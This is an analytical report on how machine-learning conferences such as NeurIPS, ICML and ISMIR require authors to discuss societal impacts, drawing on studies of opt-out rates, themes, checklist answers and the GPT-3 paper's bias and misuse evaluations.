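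In the main track, about 45 percent of 2,074 such explanations had ten words or fewer, including 213 that were blank. Authors who answered "no" left the explanation blank 17.1 percent of the time when asked whether they had discussed the risks of their work, compared with 3.1 percent when asked whether they had disclosed their use of AI assistants.

Jinnath and Zhao also found that 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, or 15.5 percent, contradicted themselves (their abstract gives 6 percent). For example, authors could say they had neither used nor created any data, code or models, and then say they had documented them.

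The contradictions suggest haste, though a better form would have blocked them. Word counts are a cruder measure, and Jinnath and Zhao concede that a ten-word explanation can be adequate. The findings are also weak evidence about impact statements, which authors have to write rather than complete by ticking boxes.

Language models are changing how authors do this work. When NeurIPS tested its AI checklist assistant in 2024, authors who used it more than once almost always changed their answers between uses. For more than half of the answers they changed, they more than doubled the length of their explanation. They may have noticed real gaps or learned what kind of answer the assistant accepted.

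Other tools help authors draft their checklist responses. Jinnath and Zhao mention one from 2025, called ConfReady. There appear to be no published figures on how many authors use a language model to draft their checklist or impact statement. An assistant that questions a draft can give its author something new to think about, but an author who has a model write the draft may skip one of the few times when researchers say they consider consequences at all. Long, fluent statements are also becoming poor evidence that anyone gave them much thought.

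### What authors can still change by the deadline

Authors who consider consequences only in the final week, like reviewers, do so after the research is done. They cannot easily ask permission from, for example, thousands of people whose photographs are already in the training data, and if they decide that the project was a bad idea, they have to give up a finished paper. A doctoral student told Do and colleagues that ethics statements may make researchers think about consequences "when they are writing" rather than "when they are designing studies".

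In the same interviews, 18 of the 20 participants had seen their research have unintended consequences, and 13 of them described how this affected later decisions. Some adjusted or dropped a project, and others found a new direction. In the cases that Do and colleagues describe in detail, researchers responded to reactions from people who had encountered the work. One put more effort into content moderation after testers found some of an application's content inappropriate. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project.

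Researchers lose much less if they consider possible harms at the start of a project. One doctoral student's adviser turned down an idea early in the degree because it could have harmful uses. A team that reaches the same conclusion at the deadline loses months of work and a publication. Some industry researchers told Deng and colleagues that they would prefer to fill in an impact assessment when a project begins and return to it as the work develops.

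In a company, a statement in a paper can come too late to warn even colleagues. One researcher who worked on AI models that describe images explained the models' limitations in a paper, but by the time it was published, the product team had already built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

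## What authors disclosed when a statement was compulsory

In 2020, about nine in ten NeurIPS papers included some discussion of the work's broader impact, a subject the field's most influential papers had almost entirely left out. Most discussions were a single short paragraph, and their quality varied widely.

### Influential papers before the rule

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and graded how far its authors had considered negative consequences. Ninety-eight papers contained no mention of them. One contained a mention of possible harm without discussion, and one contained a discussion. None earned the top grade, for deepening the reader's understanding of a harm.

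The grading seems reliable. Pairs of annotators graded 40 percent of the papers independently and reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 on this question (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They were generous, since they could give the top grade to a sufficiently detailed discussion even if it did not convince them. The 98 papers included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video, although the dangers of facial surveillance and deepfakes were already well known.

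Most authors also left out benefits to society. They mentioned no societal need for the work in 68 of the 100 papers, and rigorously justified a link to one in only four. Most wrote about neither benefits nor costs to society, whereas Hecht and colleagues had complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and omit the costs. They instead justified their projects by the needs of other machine learning researchers, such as better performance on a standard test.

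These papers are an imperfect baseline for 2020. Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers, which may differ from ordinary ones, and some were 12 years old when NeurIPS introduced its rule. The annotators would also have missed a remark about harm in the middle of a paper. Still, if authors had commonly discussed harm before 2020, the annotators would probably have found signs of it in more than two of the 100 papers.

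### How many authors opted out

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. They assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt, read the other 361, and classified 185 statements, or 10 percent of the total, as opt-outs.

Seventy-four of the short statements were hard to classify. For example, some authors implied that the requirement didn't apply to them but then mentioned real-world applications, and others wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. The opt-out rate would have been 7.4 percent if they had counted none and 11.3 percent if they had counted all 74. The 60-word threshold may affect the rate more, because an author can easily write 80 words explaining that a theorem has no consequences for society.

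Opt-outs were much more common in some fields than in others.

| Primary subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theory papers included a statement even though NeurIPS let theorists opt out. Some theorists may have found the question worthwhile. Others may have written a statement as a precaution, since they did not know how reviewers would react to an opt-out.

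Across all fields, statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138, with a few very long ones raising the mean. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, had 4,337 words. NeurIPS had given authors a 191-word example, which may have suggested that a paragraph was enough.

The length of a statement is a poor guide to how much harm a kind of research could do. Statements in computer vision, the field behind facial recognition, averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language processing, even excluding the GPT-3 paper. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States had longer statements than papers whose authors all worked in China (182 words against 135), but this may be because writing in English was harder for many of the authors in China.

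The 90 percent of authors who did not opt out include an unknown number who named no harm. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors discussed only benefits, some wrote only about their technical field, and some considered only immediate effects, such as those within the next six months. Some wrote about reproducibility instead.

### Counting positive and negative words

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", taken from the word database WordNet, to see whether authors favored positive impacts. Statements contained an average of 4.6 positive terms and 3.6 negative ones. Ninety percent had at least one positive term, and 80 percent at least one negative term. Authors also used synonyms of "strength" about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation", 1.3 times per statement against 0.6.

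Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a "crude proxy". They point out that authors who say their method could be used in healthcare probably mean this as a benefit, but may not use any of the positive words. The counts can also miss harms, since a warning that police could use a system to identify protesters contains no obvious synonym of "negative". The sentence "this work may have positive and negative impacts" adds one term to each count but names no specific impact. Technical language causes further errors, because "false positive" contains a positive word but refers to a mistake.

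The 80 percent figure is therefore not the share of authors who disclosed a harm, and the gap between 4.6 and 3.6 does not measure how much more attention benefits received. The conclusion that authors leaned towards benefits is more convincing because people who read the statements also reached it. According to Ashurst and colleagues, a separate close reading of 300 statements found that some authors left out negative impacts, mentioned them only briefly or denied that there were any.

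### Which effects authors wrote about

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted what authors wrote into themes. Bias came up in 24 percent of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, and privacy in 19.3 percent. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its outputs) each came up in about 10 percent. Only 19 statements, or 6.3 percent, dealt with effects on workers and jobs.

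The figure for bias alone is far above the 2 percent of earlier influential papers that mentioned any harm. However, the themes are areas of impact, which can include benefits. A statement about privacy, for example, could describe a tool that protects it or one that threatens it. The percentages therefore show what authors thought was relevant to their work and overstate how many named each harm.

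The figure for jobs is low, even though Hecht and colleagues had used lost livelihoods to illustrate what computer scientists leave out. Authors who develop general methods may not know whose jobs their methods will affect. Bias and privacy already had their own technical literature within machine learning, so authors had examples to draw on.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also recorded what authors recommended doing about negative consequences. In 62 of the 300 statements (20.7 percent), authors gave recommendations for safe and effective use. Such advice might help a careful user, but it is a proposed mitigation that depends on other people following it.

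In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined 35 preprints of accepted papers and found that authors persistently treated ethics as the responsibility of practitioners and users, not researchers. In one preprint, Hu and colleagues wrote that whether their work did good or harm "really depends on the motivation of the users". Others blamed biased data or engineering mistakes.

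### Could authors have foreseen more?

Boyarskaya and colleagues argued that authors showed "failures of imagination", a phrase they borrowed from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Authors too often considered only the people who build or buy a system and overlooked people who never chose to use it, such as an academic whom students rate on a website. Some authors counted only harm to a company, or thought only of war and mass disaster. Boyarskaya and colleagues cite three preprints as examples of the claim that academic work posed no foreseeable risk to "defense, security, and other sensitive fields", which leaves out everyday harms such as wrongly refusing someone a loan.

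They also criticised authors who assumed that work on a worthy subject could do no harm. Researchers who defend models against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model) tended to present their work as good in itself. Fairness researchers sometimes ignored the limits of their own methods. Other authors used the statement to promote their work.

Boyarskaya and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of a technology are hard to predict. They quote David Collingridge, who argued in 1982 that by the time those consequences are clear, changing the technology has become expensive. In their example, developers built general sentiment classifiers to judge whether product reviews were favorable, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. It would be harsh to blame the original developers for not predicting that use.

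But many of the failures they describe had little to do with predicting the future. An author can recognise that a system may harm people other than its users, or admit uncertainty instead of ruling out harm, without foreseeing a new use. Some authors did both. Sharma and Kaul, for example, warned that their work could hurt people who earn money by labelling data online.

The criticism is limited as evidence because Boyarskaya and colleagues did not report how many of the 35 preprints showed each problem, and some authors may have improved their statements before publication. One paper can also fall into more than one category. Hu and colleagues, who said that harm depended on users' motives, are also among the good examples because they considered effects on researchers, engineers and society separately.

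### A strong statement and an evasive one

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID*, developed a method for re-identification, or recognising the same person or vehicle in footage from different cameras. They listed benefits for shops, transport and security, then warned that malicious people could use the technology to track pedestrians or vehicles across several CCTV cameras without consent. They also noted that researchers often train such systems on surveillance footage of people who probably did not know they were being recorded.

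Their main proposal was for governments to regulate the technology, which required nothing of the authors. But they also urged researchers to stop using DukeMTMC, a multi-camera dataset that was no longer available because of a violation of data-collection terms, and said they would not evaluate their own method on it. An early abstract had reported a 14.6 percent improvement on a DukeMTMC benchmark. The results that accompany the statement use other datasets for the same kind of comparison. The authors appear to have given up a favorable result, although it is unclear from the text whether the impact requirement, a reviewer or something else led them to do so.

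In their statement, Ge and colleagues warned that the system could misidentify people and that their datasets did not represent the wider population. However, they evaluated the system by its overall matching accuracy, which does not show whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. They also put their code online, where the malicious users they worried about could download it.

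As an example of an evasive statement, Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a preprint by Wang and colleagues, who wrote that if their method failed in "some extreme circumstances", it would confuse researchers or engineers, but that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

Wang and colleagues did not say in this passage which circumstances they meant, so a reader cannot check the prediction. They also traced the effects only as far as engineers, although engineers build systems that affect other people, and a confused engineer may release a faulty one. Because they ruled out all harm, they had nothing to mitigate. Even NeurIPS's opt-out sentence was more cautious, because it ruled out only "foreseeable" consequences.

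Both statements satisfied the 2020 rule, and a researcher counting opt-ins would treat them alike. Counting negative words would hardly help tell them apart, since Wang and colleagues used the word "negative" to deny there was a problem.

### Severe misuse and loss of control

Bias and loss of privacy are serious harms, but some researchers worry about much larger ones, such as criminals or governments using AI to cause mass casualties, or people losing the ability to correct or stop an AI system. Neither danger is among the main themes in the published analyses of the 2020 statements. The counts in those analyses aren't enough to tell whether authors ignored these dangers.

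Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 most frequent words they considered related to societal impact. "Safety" ranked last on the list, with 202 occurrences, so a word such as "weapons" could have appeared 150 times without being included.

The word "safety" appeared 202 times, so at most 202 of the 1,898 papers, or 10.6 percent, used it in their statements. The true number is probably lower because some authors would have used it more than once. At most 6 percent of papers used "malicious" and at most 4.2 percent used "surveillance". Authors could have described the same dangers in other words, though, and "safety" can refer to anything from a car's brakes to the control of a highly capable AI system. Counts of "defense" and "security" would also include statements that denied any risk to either.

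At least one team discussed both misuse and the difficulty of controlling more capable systems. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained language models to write summaries that people preferred. In the paper's 2022 revision, they warned that malicious actors could use the same technique to make a model better at manipulating people's beliefs, or to mass-produce abuse aimed at particular individuals. They wrote that there were "few obvious solutions". They also expected more capable AI systems to make mistakes that were harder to spot and had worse consequences.

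The researchers gave this last danger as a reason for their work, because they hoped that training on human preferences would make capable systems safer. Someone sorting impacts into good and bad might therefore record the danger as a benefit. Someone counting impacts by topic might put it under reliability, along with much smaller problems such as a classifier that works badly on blurred photographs.

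Counting how many authors considered severe risks would require someone to read the statements and record how serious each harm was, whether the authors affirmed or denied it, and whether they linked it to their own method. This is possible because Ashurst and colleagues published their full dataset. To be fair, the reader would also have to decide which papers should have mentioned such risks, since a paper on faster matrix calculations doesn't need to discuss bioweapons.

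### What the rule did to disclosure

The 2020 rule clearly got authors to write about impact. Almost every accepted paper had an impact section in the year NeurIPS required one, which a gradual rise in concern about AI would not explain. The number of separate statements fell after NeurIPS made them optional in 2021.

The increase in the number of harms disclosed is harder to measure. The analyses show that many authors wrote about subjects such as bias and privacy, which suggests a large increase over the almost complete lack of discussion that Birhane and colleagues found. But the 90 percent who opted in and the 80 percent who used a negative word did not necessarily name a harm.

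Authors had written so little about harm before 2020 that there is hardly any earlier text against which to judge the quality of that year's statements, and readers may have learned something new from even a mediocre paragraph. Authors could meet the 2020 requirement without saying who might be hurt, how it would happen or what they had done to prevent it. Ashurst and colleagues caution that one year is not enough to judge what such a requirement could achieve.

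## Disclosure under optional statements, checklists and standard sentences

In 2021, when NeurIPS no longer required a separate impact section, about a third of accepted papers discussed impact, down from nine in ten the year before. Few of those discussions described any step to reduce harm. Comparable counts do not appear to exist for the current NeurIPS checklist or ICML's mandatory statement, so the evidence on both comes from individual papers, one experiment and related fields.

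### From 90 percent to 33 percent

Ashurst and colleagues found that 1,713 of the 1,898 papers accepted in 2020 (90 percent) had an impact statement that was not an opt-out. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, reports impact discussions in 768 of the 2,334 papers accepted in 2021 (32.9 percent). The comparison is close to a natural experiment, because NeurIPS changed the rule for everyone at once and researchers are unlikely to have lost interest in the subject within a year, although the two teams measured slightly different things.

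In 2020 every paper had an impact section, and Ashurst and colleagues read the short ones to find the opt-outs. In 2021 authors could discuss impact anywhere, so Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searched each paper and its supplementary PDF for five phrases, including "broader impact", "societal impact" and "negative impact". The program extracted the text from the first match to the next section heading, and they counted any match as an impact statement.

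A sentence denying that a theorem has any societal impact would therefore count as a statement in 2021 but could count as an opt-out in 2020. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements and found the claim that theoretical work has no societal impact in 18 of them (7.8 percent). If all 18 were opt-outs, the 2021 figure would fall to about 30 percent.

The program could also pick up text unrelated to society, such as a remark on the "negative impact" of noisy data. The 2021 checklist question contained the words "negative societal impacts", so a printed checklist could produce a match unless the researchers screened it out. They compared the extracted text with the original PDF for 72 papers and later revised the program, but did not report how often it was wrong.

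The search could also have missed discussions of impact, since an author can warn about police surveillance without using any of the five phrases. Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found none that discussed impact. Because the sample is small, the usual 95 percent standard still allows for missed discussions in up to 22 percent of the 1,566 papers. That would raise the 2021 figure to about 48 percent, which is still far below 90 percent, so errors in the search cannot explain most of the fall.

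The change in what authors were asked to write matters more. In 2020 an author who saw only benefits still had to write a section, and some sections covered only benefits. In 2021 NeurIPS asked only about negative impacts, so an author who saw none had no reason to write anything. The number of papers that named a harm therefore probably fell by less than the number with a statement, but nobody has counted harms in the same way for both years.

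The discussion also counted toward the page limit in 2021, so some authors put it in the supplementary material. Of the 768 papers with a statement, 80.7 percent had it in the main text, and about 150 had it only in an appendix. About 27 percent of accepted papers discussed impact in the main text.

The median statement in the main text was 113 words long, compared with 136 in 2020 by Liu and colleagues' figures. Authors had less space and only half of the original subject to cover, which could have shortened statements even if only the most committed authors kept writing them.

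Both counts leave out rejected papers. If reviewers preferred papers that discussed impact, the share among all submissions would have been lower than 90 percent in 2020 and lower than 33 percent in 2021. This preference is unlikely to have changed enough in a year to produce the gap of 57 percentage points. The compulsory section was probably the main reason most authors wrote about impact in 2020, and a checklist question did not get most of them to continue.

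### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Liu and colleagues coded the 231 sampled statements by theme. A statement could have several themes.

| Content of the statement | Number | Share of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive impacts | 84 | 36% |
| Harm from using the method outside its intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Harm from malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| A proposed mitigation | 26 | 11% |
| Harm from biased data or a biased earlier model | 23 | 10% |
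| A claim that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 7.8% |
| A mitigation that the authors carried out | 5 | 2.2% |

(For biased data, the published percentage is 14, but 23 of 231 is 10 percent.)

More than a third of the authors discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had told them to focus on harms. Most of them also discussed harms, and two argued that the benefits were greater.

Liu and colleagues read the 33 statements about malicious users as a sign that authors felt powerless, because a determined criminal will misuse almost anything. This reading seems a little harsh, since pointing out possible misuse is part of what the conference wanted. Their more damaging observation is that authors kept returning to a short list of dangers, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though at least one team mentioned biochemical weapons.

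Many authors left the problem to somebody else. Some told practitioners to take "care" without explaining what that would involve. In one paper, the authors wrote that clustering methods, which sort data into groups, have known problems with fairness and privacy and that theirs would add no new ones. This may well be true of any single clustering paper, but if every author in the field reasons this way, nobody has to deal with the problems.

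The 26 proposed mitigations also varied in quality. One team working with hospitals listed technical settings that would make it harder for an attacker to recover patients' data. Another team wanted someone to ensure that its method could not be used for any purpose with negative social impacts, but did not say how.

As an example of a mitigation that authors carried out, Liu and colleagues cite a paper on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its authors worried about the environmental cost of training and offered an approximation that needed much less computation. This reduces the harm from each run, but machine learning researchers want faster algorithms anyway, so the authors might have developed it without thinking about the environment.

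If the sample is representative, about 17 of the 768 statements described a mitigation that the authors had carried out. This estimate is based on only five cases, so it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 5 percent of statements, or roughly 5 to 38 papers. As a share of all 2,334 accepted papers, the estimate is 0.7 percent, with a range of about 0.2 to 1.6 percent.

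These figures cover only mitigations that authors reported in the extracted passages. If a team filtered dangerous material out of its dataset and described this in the methods section, that work would not be counted. The figures do not show that the checklist caused the five mitigations, but they do show that authors seldom used an impact statement to report protective work, even when they chose to write one.

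### How authors answer the checklist now

A few recent papers illustrate the range of answers to the NeurIPS checklist question on broader impacts, though not how common each kind is.

Some authors who answer "yes" name a harm in the checklist itself. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), for example, mentions the risk that people will rely too much on a language model to pick out relevant features of the data. It also mentions the higher cost of access to the model, which is more a drawback for users than a harm to society. *ARA* (2026), which presents an automated way to assess whether research can be reproduced, says in its checklist that it discusses what such tools could do to the "social contract" of peer review.

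Other papers use the checklist only to point to other sections. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a biology paper, refers readers to its introduction, its discussion and a "detailed impact statement" in Appendix D. Readers have to check those sections to learn whether the paper names any harm.

*ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, gives conflicting answers to consecutive questions. Its answer on the Code of Ethics says that the authors identified no negative societal impacts. Its answer on broader impacts warns that people could game the system by farming citations or could trust automated scores too much. The second answer is useful, but it casts doubt on how carefully the first was written.

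The negative answers are harder to interpret. In *ModHiFi*, Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025) presented a way to make a trained model run faster by removing parts of it. They answered "no" because the work was foundational and had no particular application. Making models cheaper to run advances capability, but this answer is within the rules because NeurIPS asks authors to point out only harms to which their work has a direct path.

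Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied why neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions. They answered "n/a", which in the NeurIPS guidelines means that the work has no societal impact. Yet they explained that their method could accelerate the development of neural networks and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI", though none of those risks was specific to their work. Both they and Xu and colleagues had discussed benefits in their papers but not harms, but Xu and colleagues answered "no". Someone who counted only the answers would put the two papers in different categories and miss Rudoler, Tan and colleagues' candid statement about risk.

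Greenstein and Hallak (2026), in *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step*, also answered "n/a". Their paper is about the mathematics of optimization and plausibly has no direct path to harm. They added that they could include a discussion of broader impact later "if required by venue policy". They treated the discussion as something to write for the conference, much as some 2020 authors had treated the compulsory section.

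There appears to be no published count of how NeurIPS authors answer this question. The nearest large count is from EMNLP, where Jinnath and Zhao report that 53 percent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. They consider this figure far too high because they think no author should do so. That is a demanding standard, since some papers on grammar or evaluation statistics may have no risk worth describing. Still, EMNLP covers language technology, which is closer to public use than much of what NeurIPS publishes.

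Authors may also feel pressure to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite Magnusson and colleagues' 2023 study of 10,405 submissions to language conferences, which found that papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist were accepted more often. Careful researchers can honestly answer "yes" more often and write better papers, so the answers may not have influenced reviewers. But an author who knows about the pattern has a reason to look for a way to justify a "yes".

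### Can a language model improve the answers?

In 2024, NeurIPS tested an AI assistant meant to improve authors' checklist answers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, gave each paper and its authors' checklist to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. For each question, the model judged whether the answer fitted the paper and suggested improvements. Authors used the assistant voluntarily before the deadline, and reviewers never saw the results.

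The tool received 234 submissions covering 184 papers. Authors answered "yes" to most questions, but many chose "n/a" for impacts and for safeguards. This is the closest thing to a count for NeurIPS, although the authors were volunteers and some were still drafting their answers.

Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, and for three of these they had changed their answer on impacts from "n/a" to "yes". They may have added a discussion of harm or noticed one that was already there. Three is a small number, given that every author received feedback from the tool to improve at least eight of their 15 answers.

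In the follow-up survey, 14 authors planned to write better justifications in the checklist, which was the most common plan, and six planned to add details about experiments, datasets or computing resources. The main themes listed by Goldberg and colleagues did not include a new discussion of societal harm, a safeguard or a safety evaluation. Five authors said they had received useful feedback but had no room in the paper to act on it. Lack of space would also affect any new discussion of harm in the main text.

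The tool's scores were particularly unreliable on ethics. Goldberg and colleagues ran it several times on the same papers. For 14 of the 15 questions, the scores varied significantly less between runs on one paper than between different papers. The exception was the question on the Code of Ethics, where scores varied about as much between runs as between papers. The researchers also found that an author could get better scores without changing the paper by having an AI system rewrite the justifications, including with fabricated claims.

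Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but this last problem would remain if the tool scores answers on their wording. A conference that used such a tool to enforce the checklist might get more polished justifications but no more disclosure in the papers.

### ICML's standard sentence

ICML requires an impact statement, so the useful figure would be the share of authors who use only the standard sentence. No one appears to have published this figure.

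Authors who used the NeurIPS opt-out in 2020 denied that their work had any foreseeable consequences for society. Those who copy the ICML sentence say there are many, but none that needs highlighting. The ICML sentence is easier to defend because it doesn't deny consequences, but readers learn just as little from it about what could go wrong. ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, and readers cannot tell from the sentence whether they did.

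Jessica Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, wrote that the sentence sounded like what she would expect authors to think even without a requirement. Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had worked on the studies of the 2020 and 2021 NeurIPS statements. She recalled that many of those statements used words such as "privacy" or "fairness" without engaging with existing research.

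She proposed moving the discussion into the related-work section, where authors describe earlier research, and having them cite published criticism of similar technology. Authors already know how to do this and expect reviewers to object if they miss an important paper. Many also write that section early, when they may still be able to change the project. The proposal revives Hecht and colleagues' demand that researchers support claims about harms with citations.

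A reader of the blog objected that authors would rush to cite any critical paper they could find just before the deadline. Researchers would then compete to write the standard critique of each technology, which everyone would cite whether or not it was good. Hullman conceded that citations could become an industry of their own but was less pessimistic. The objection is plausible because many authors already leave their statements to the last minute. But readers can look up a cited paper and judge it, which they can't do with a sentence that names no harm.

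Counting the standard sentence would be easy, since ICML publishes the statements of accepted papers and the wording has barely changed. The count would need to separate authors who used the sentence alone from those who added something specific, and theory from applied work. A high rate among theorists might only mean that they were following the rules, while a high rate among people who build image generators would be more worrying.

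### Optional and compulsory statements in music research

Research on AI and music offers a rare comparison between optional and compulsory statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined two music technology conferences and 25 prominent papers on music generation.

The ISMIR conference gave authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024. Only 37 of 133 papers (28 percent) used it. Six of the 37 statements said only that an ethics board had approved the study, and two others did not discuss the ethical impact of the work. The remaining 29, or 22 percent of all papers, discussed possible harm.

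The ISMIR page did not count toward the page limit, whereas NeurIPS authors in 2021 had to fit their discussion within the limit or put it in an appendix. A similar share of authors wrote something at both conferences. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that most NeurIPS authors stopped writing about impacts, although the two communities differ in other ways.

The second conference, NIME, covers new musical instruments and interfaces and requires an ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues found a statement in 49 of the 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, machine learning or neural networks. Most statements followed the wording of the guidelines closely, and few went beyond matters such as funding and participant recruitment. NIME had asked for this kind of information, including conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare. The result shows that requiring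 a statement produces text on whatever subject the conference specifies, which need not be harm to society.

The ISMIR statements were short, with a median of 148 words, but many named harms particular to music. Thirteen of the 29 dealt with copyright infringement. Music researchers can easily picture who might lose work, and eight statements dealt with musicians and other workers losing income to the technology. Effects on jobs came up in only about 6 percent of the 2020 NeurIPS statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read.

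Only 13 of the 25 prominent papers had an ethics statement, and only two of those discussed potential copyright infringement. Most of the 25 had authors from companies, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of admitting that risk. The paper on a system called Moûsai disclosed that about 50,000 songs had been collected from Spotify, but used its ethics statement to argue that this was legal. Another system, VampNet, was trained on hundreds of thousands of songs collected from the internet, and its paper had no ethics statement.

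### Presence, specificity and visibility

| Design | How many papers have a statement or answer | How specific it is | Where readers find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional discussion (NeurIPS 2021, ISMIR 2024) | 33% at NeurIPS, 28% at ISMIR | Varies; 29 of 37 ISMIR statements discussed possible harms | In the paper, or sometimes only in an appendix |
| Checklist answer (NeurIPS now) | Nearly all, since NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist | A sentence or two, which may only point to another section | At the end of the PDF |
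| Compulsory statement with a standard sentence (ICML) | Nearly all | Anything from a full discussion to a sentence that names no harm; no count exists | In a separate section before the references |

An optional discussion is a better sign that its author had something to say than a required one. But when a paper has no discussion, readers can't tell whether the author looked for harms and found none or never looked. The checklist partly solves this problem because authors have to explain a "no" or "n/a", and an explanation like the one from Rudoler and colleagues gives readers information that is missing from the rest of the paper.

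Barnett and colleagues criticised the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious and said it did not reach the papers' readers. NeurIPS now publishes the checklist with each paper, so the second complaint is only partly fair. But the checklist comes after the references and any appendices, according to the instructions printed in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), and few people are likely to read it there unless they are looking for it.

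The position of a warning in a paper matters most to readers outside the field. A bank's fraud team reading an ICML paper on voice cloning would find any warning under its own heading near the end of the main text. In a NeurIPS paper, the same warning might be in the introduction, an appendix or only the answer to the tenth checklist question. ICML's design is better for such readers if the authors wrote a warning instead of copying the standard sentence.

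## Whether capability papers gained safety evaluations

No one appears to have counted how many capability papers at NeurIPS or ICML included a safety evaluation, either before or after the conferences adopted their rules. Neither conference requires one, though NeurIPS imposes a general duty to inspect models and datasets for bias. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the best-known capability paper of 2020, reported tests for harm, but it came from OpenAI, which was already studying misuse before the NeurIPS rule existed.

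### What each rule asks for

Authors can name a risk, put a safeguard on the release of their model or report a safety evaluation without doing the other two. For example, they could restrict downloads of a voice-imitation model without testing how dangerous it is, or publish test results and leave downloads unrestricted.

| Rule | Naming a risk | Safeguard on release | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
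| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, with an opt-out | Not requested | Not requested |
| NeurIPS 2026 checklist | Requested; authors may answer "no" | Authors state whether they describe any for high-risk releases | Not requested |
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | Researchers should consider and communicate risks | Researchers should recommend or implement protections against security risks | Inspection for bias |
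| ICML 2026 | Reasonable effort required | Proposing mitigations strongly encouraged | "Ideally", where bias is a concern |

The duty to inspect for bias is weaker in practice than it looks because authors only have to state on the checklist whether their research conforms to the Code as a whole. They can do this without reporting an inspection. *ChartCards* (2025), for example, justifies its answer only by stating that the researchers followed the Code.

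### The GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any comparable model, and the paper's main finding was that this size let it perform new tasks after seeing a few examples.

Much of the paper's 4,337-word impact statement reports tests for bias. To test for gender bias, the researchers gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. Male words were more likely for 83 percent of 388 occupations. The logarithm of the female-to-male ratio averaged −1.11 across occupations. With natural logarithms, this means that male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones. When the researchers described the worker as "competent", the average fell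 to −2.14, which means male words were typically more than eight times as likely. With "incompetent", it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested for racial bias by generating 800 samples from each of several prompts and scoring how positive the words accompanying each race were. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" also appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. These tests count as safety evaluations, although the paper left reducing the bias to future work.

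"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, analyzed misuse mostly by studying who might misuse the model. The researchers monitored forums where people discussed fraud and malware, and consulted professional threat analysts about state-backed groups. They found no successful use of language models by the forum users and concluded that these users posed no immediate threat. The closest thing to a misuse test was an experiment in the main results, in which people tried to distinguish GPT-3's news articles from human ones and were right only 52 percent of the time. The researchers called GPT-3's ability to write such text a "concerning milestone", but the result was also evidence of the model's capability.

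The statement also covered energy use. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for a version of its predecessor, GPT-2. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computation at a million billion operations per second. Generating 100 pages of text took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

NeurIPS announced its requirement in February 2020 and the GPT-3 preprint appeared in May, so the researchers had time to respond to the rule. The title of the preprint's impact section, "Broader Impacts", suggests that they had it in mind. But their work on misuse began before the requirement. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because of concerns about misuse, and the researchers described how forum users had reacted to that release. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the impact section was an attempt to address criticism of the earlier work.

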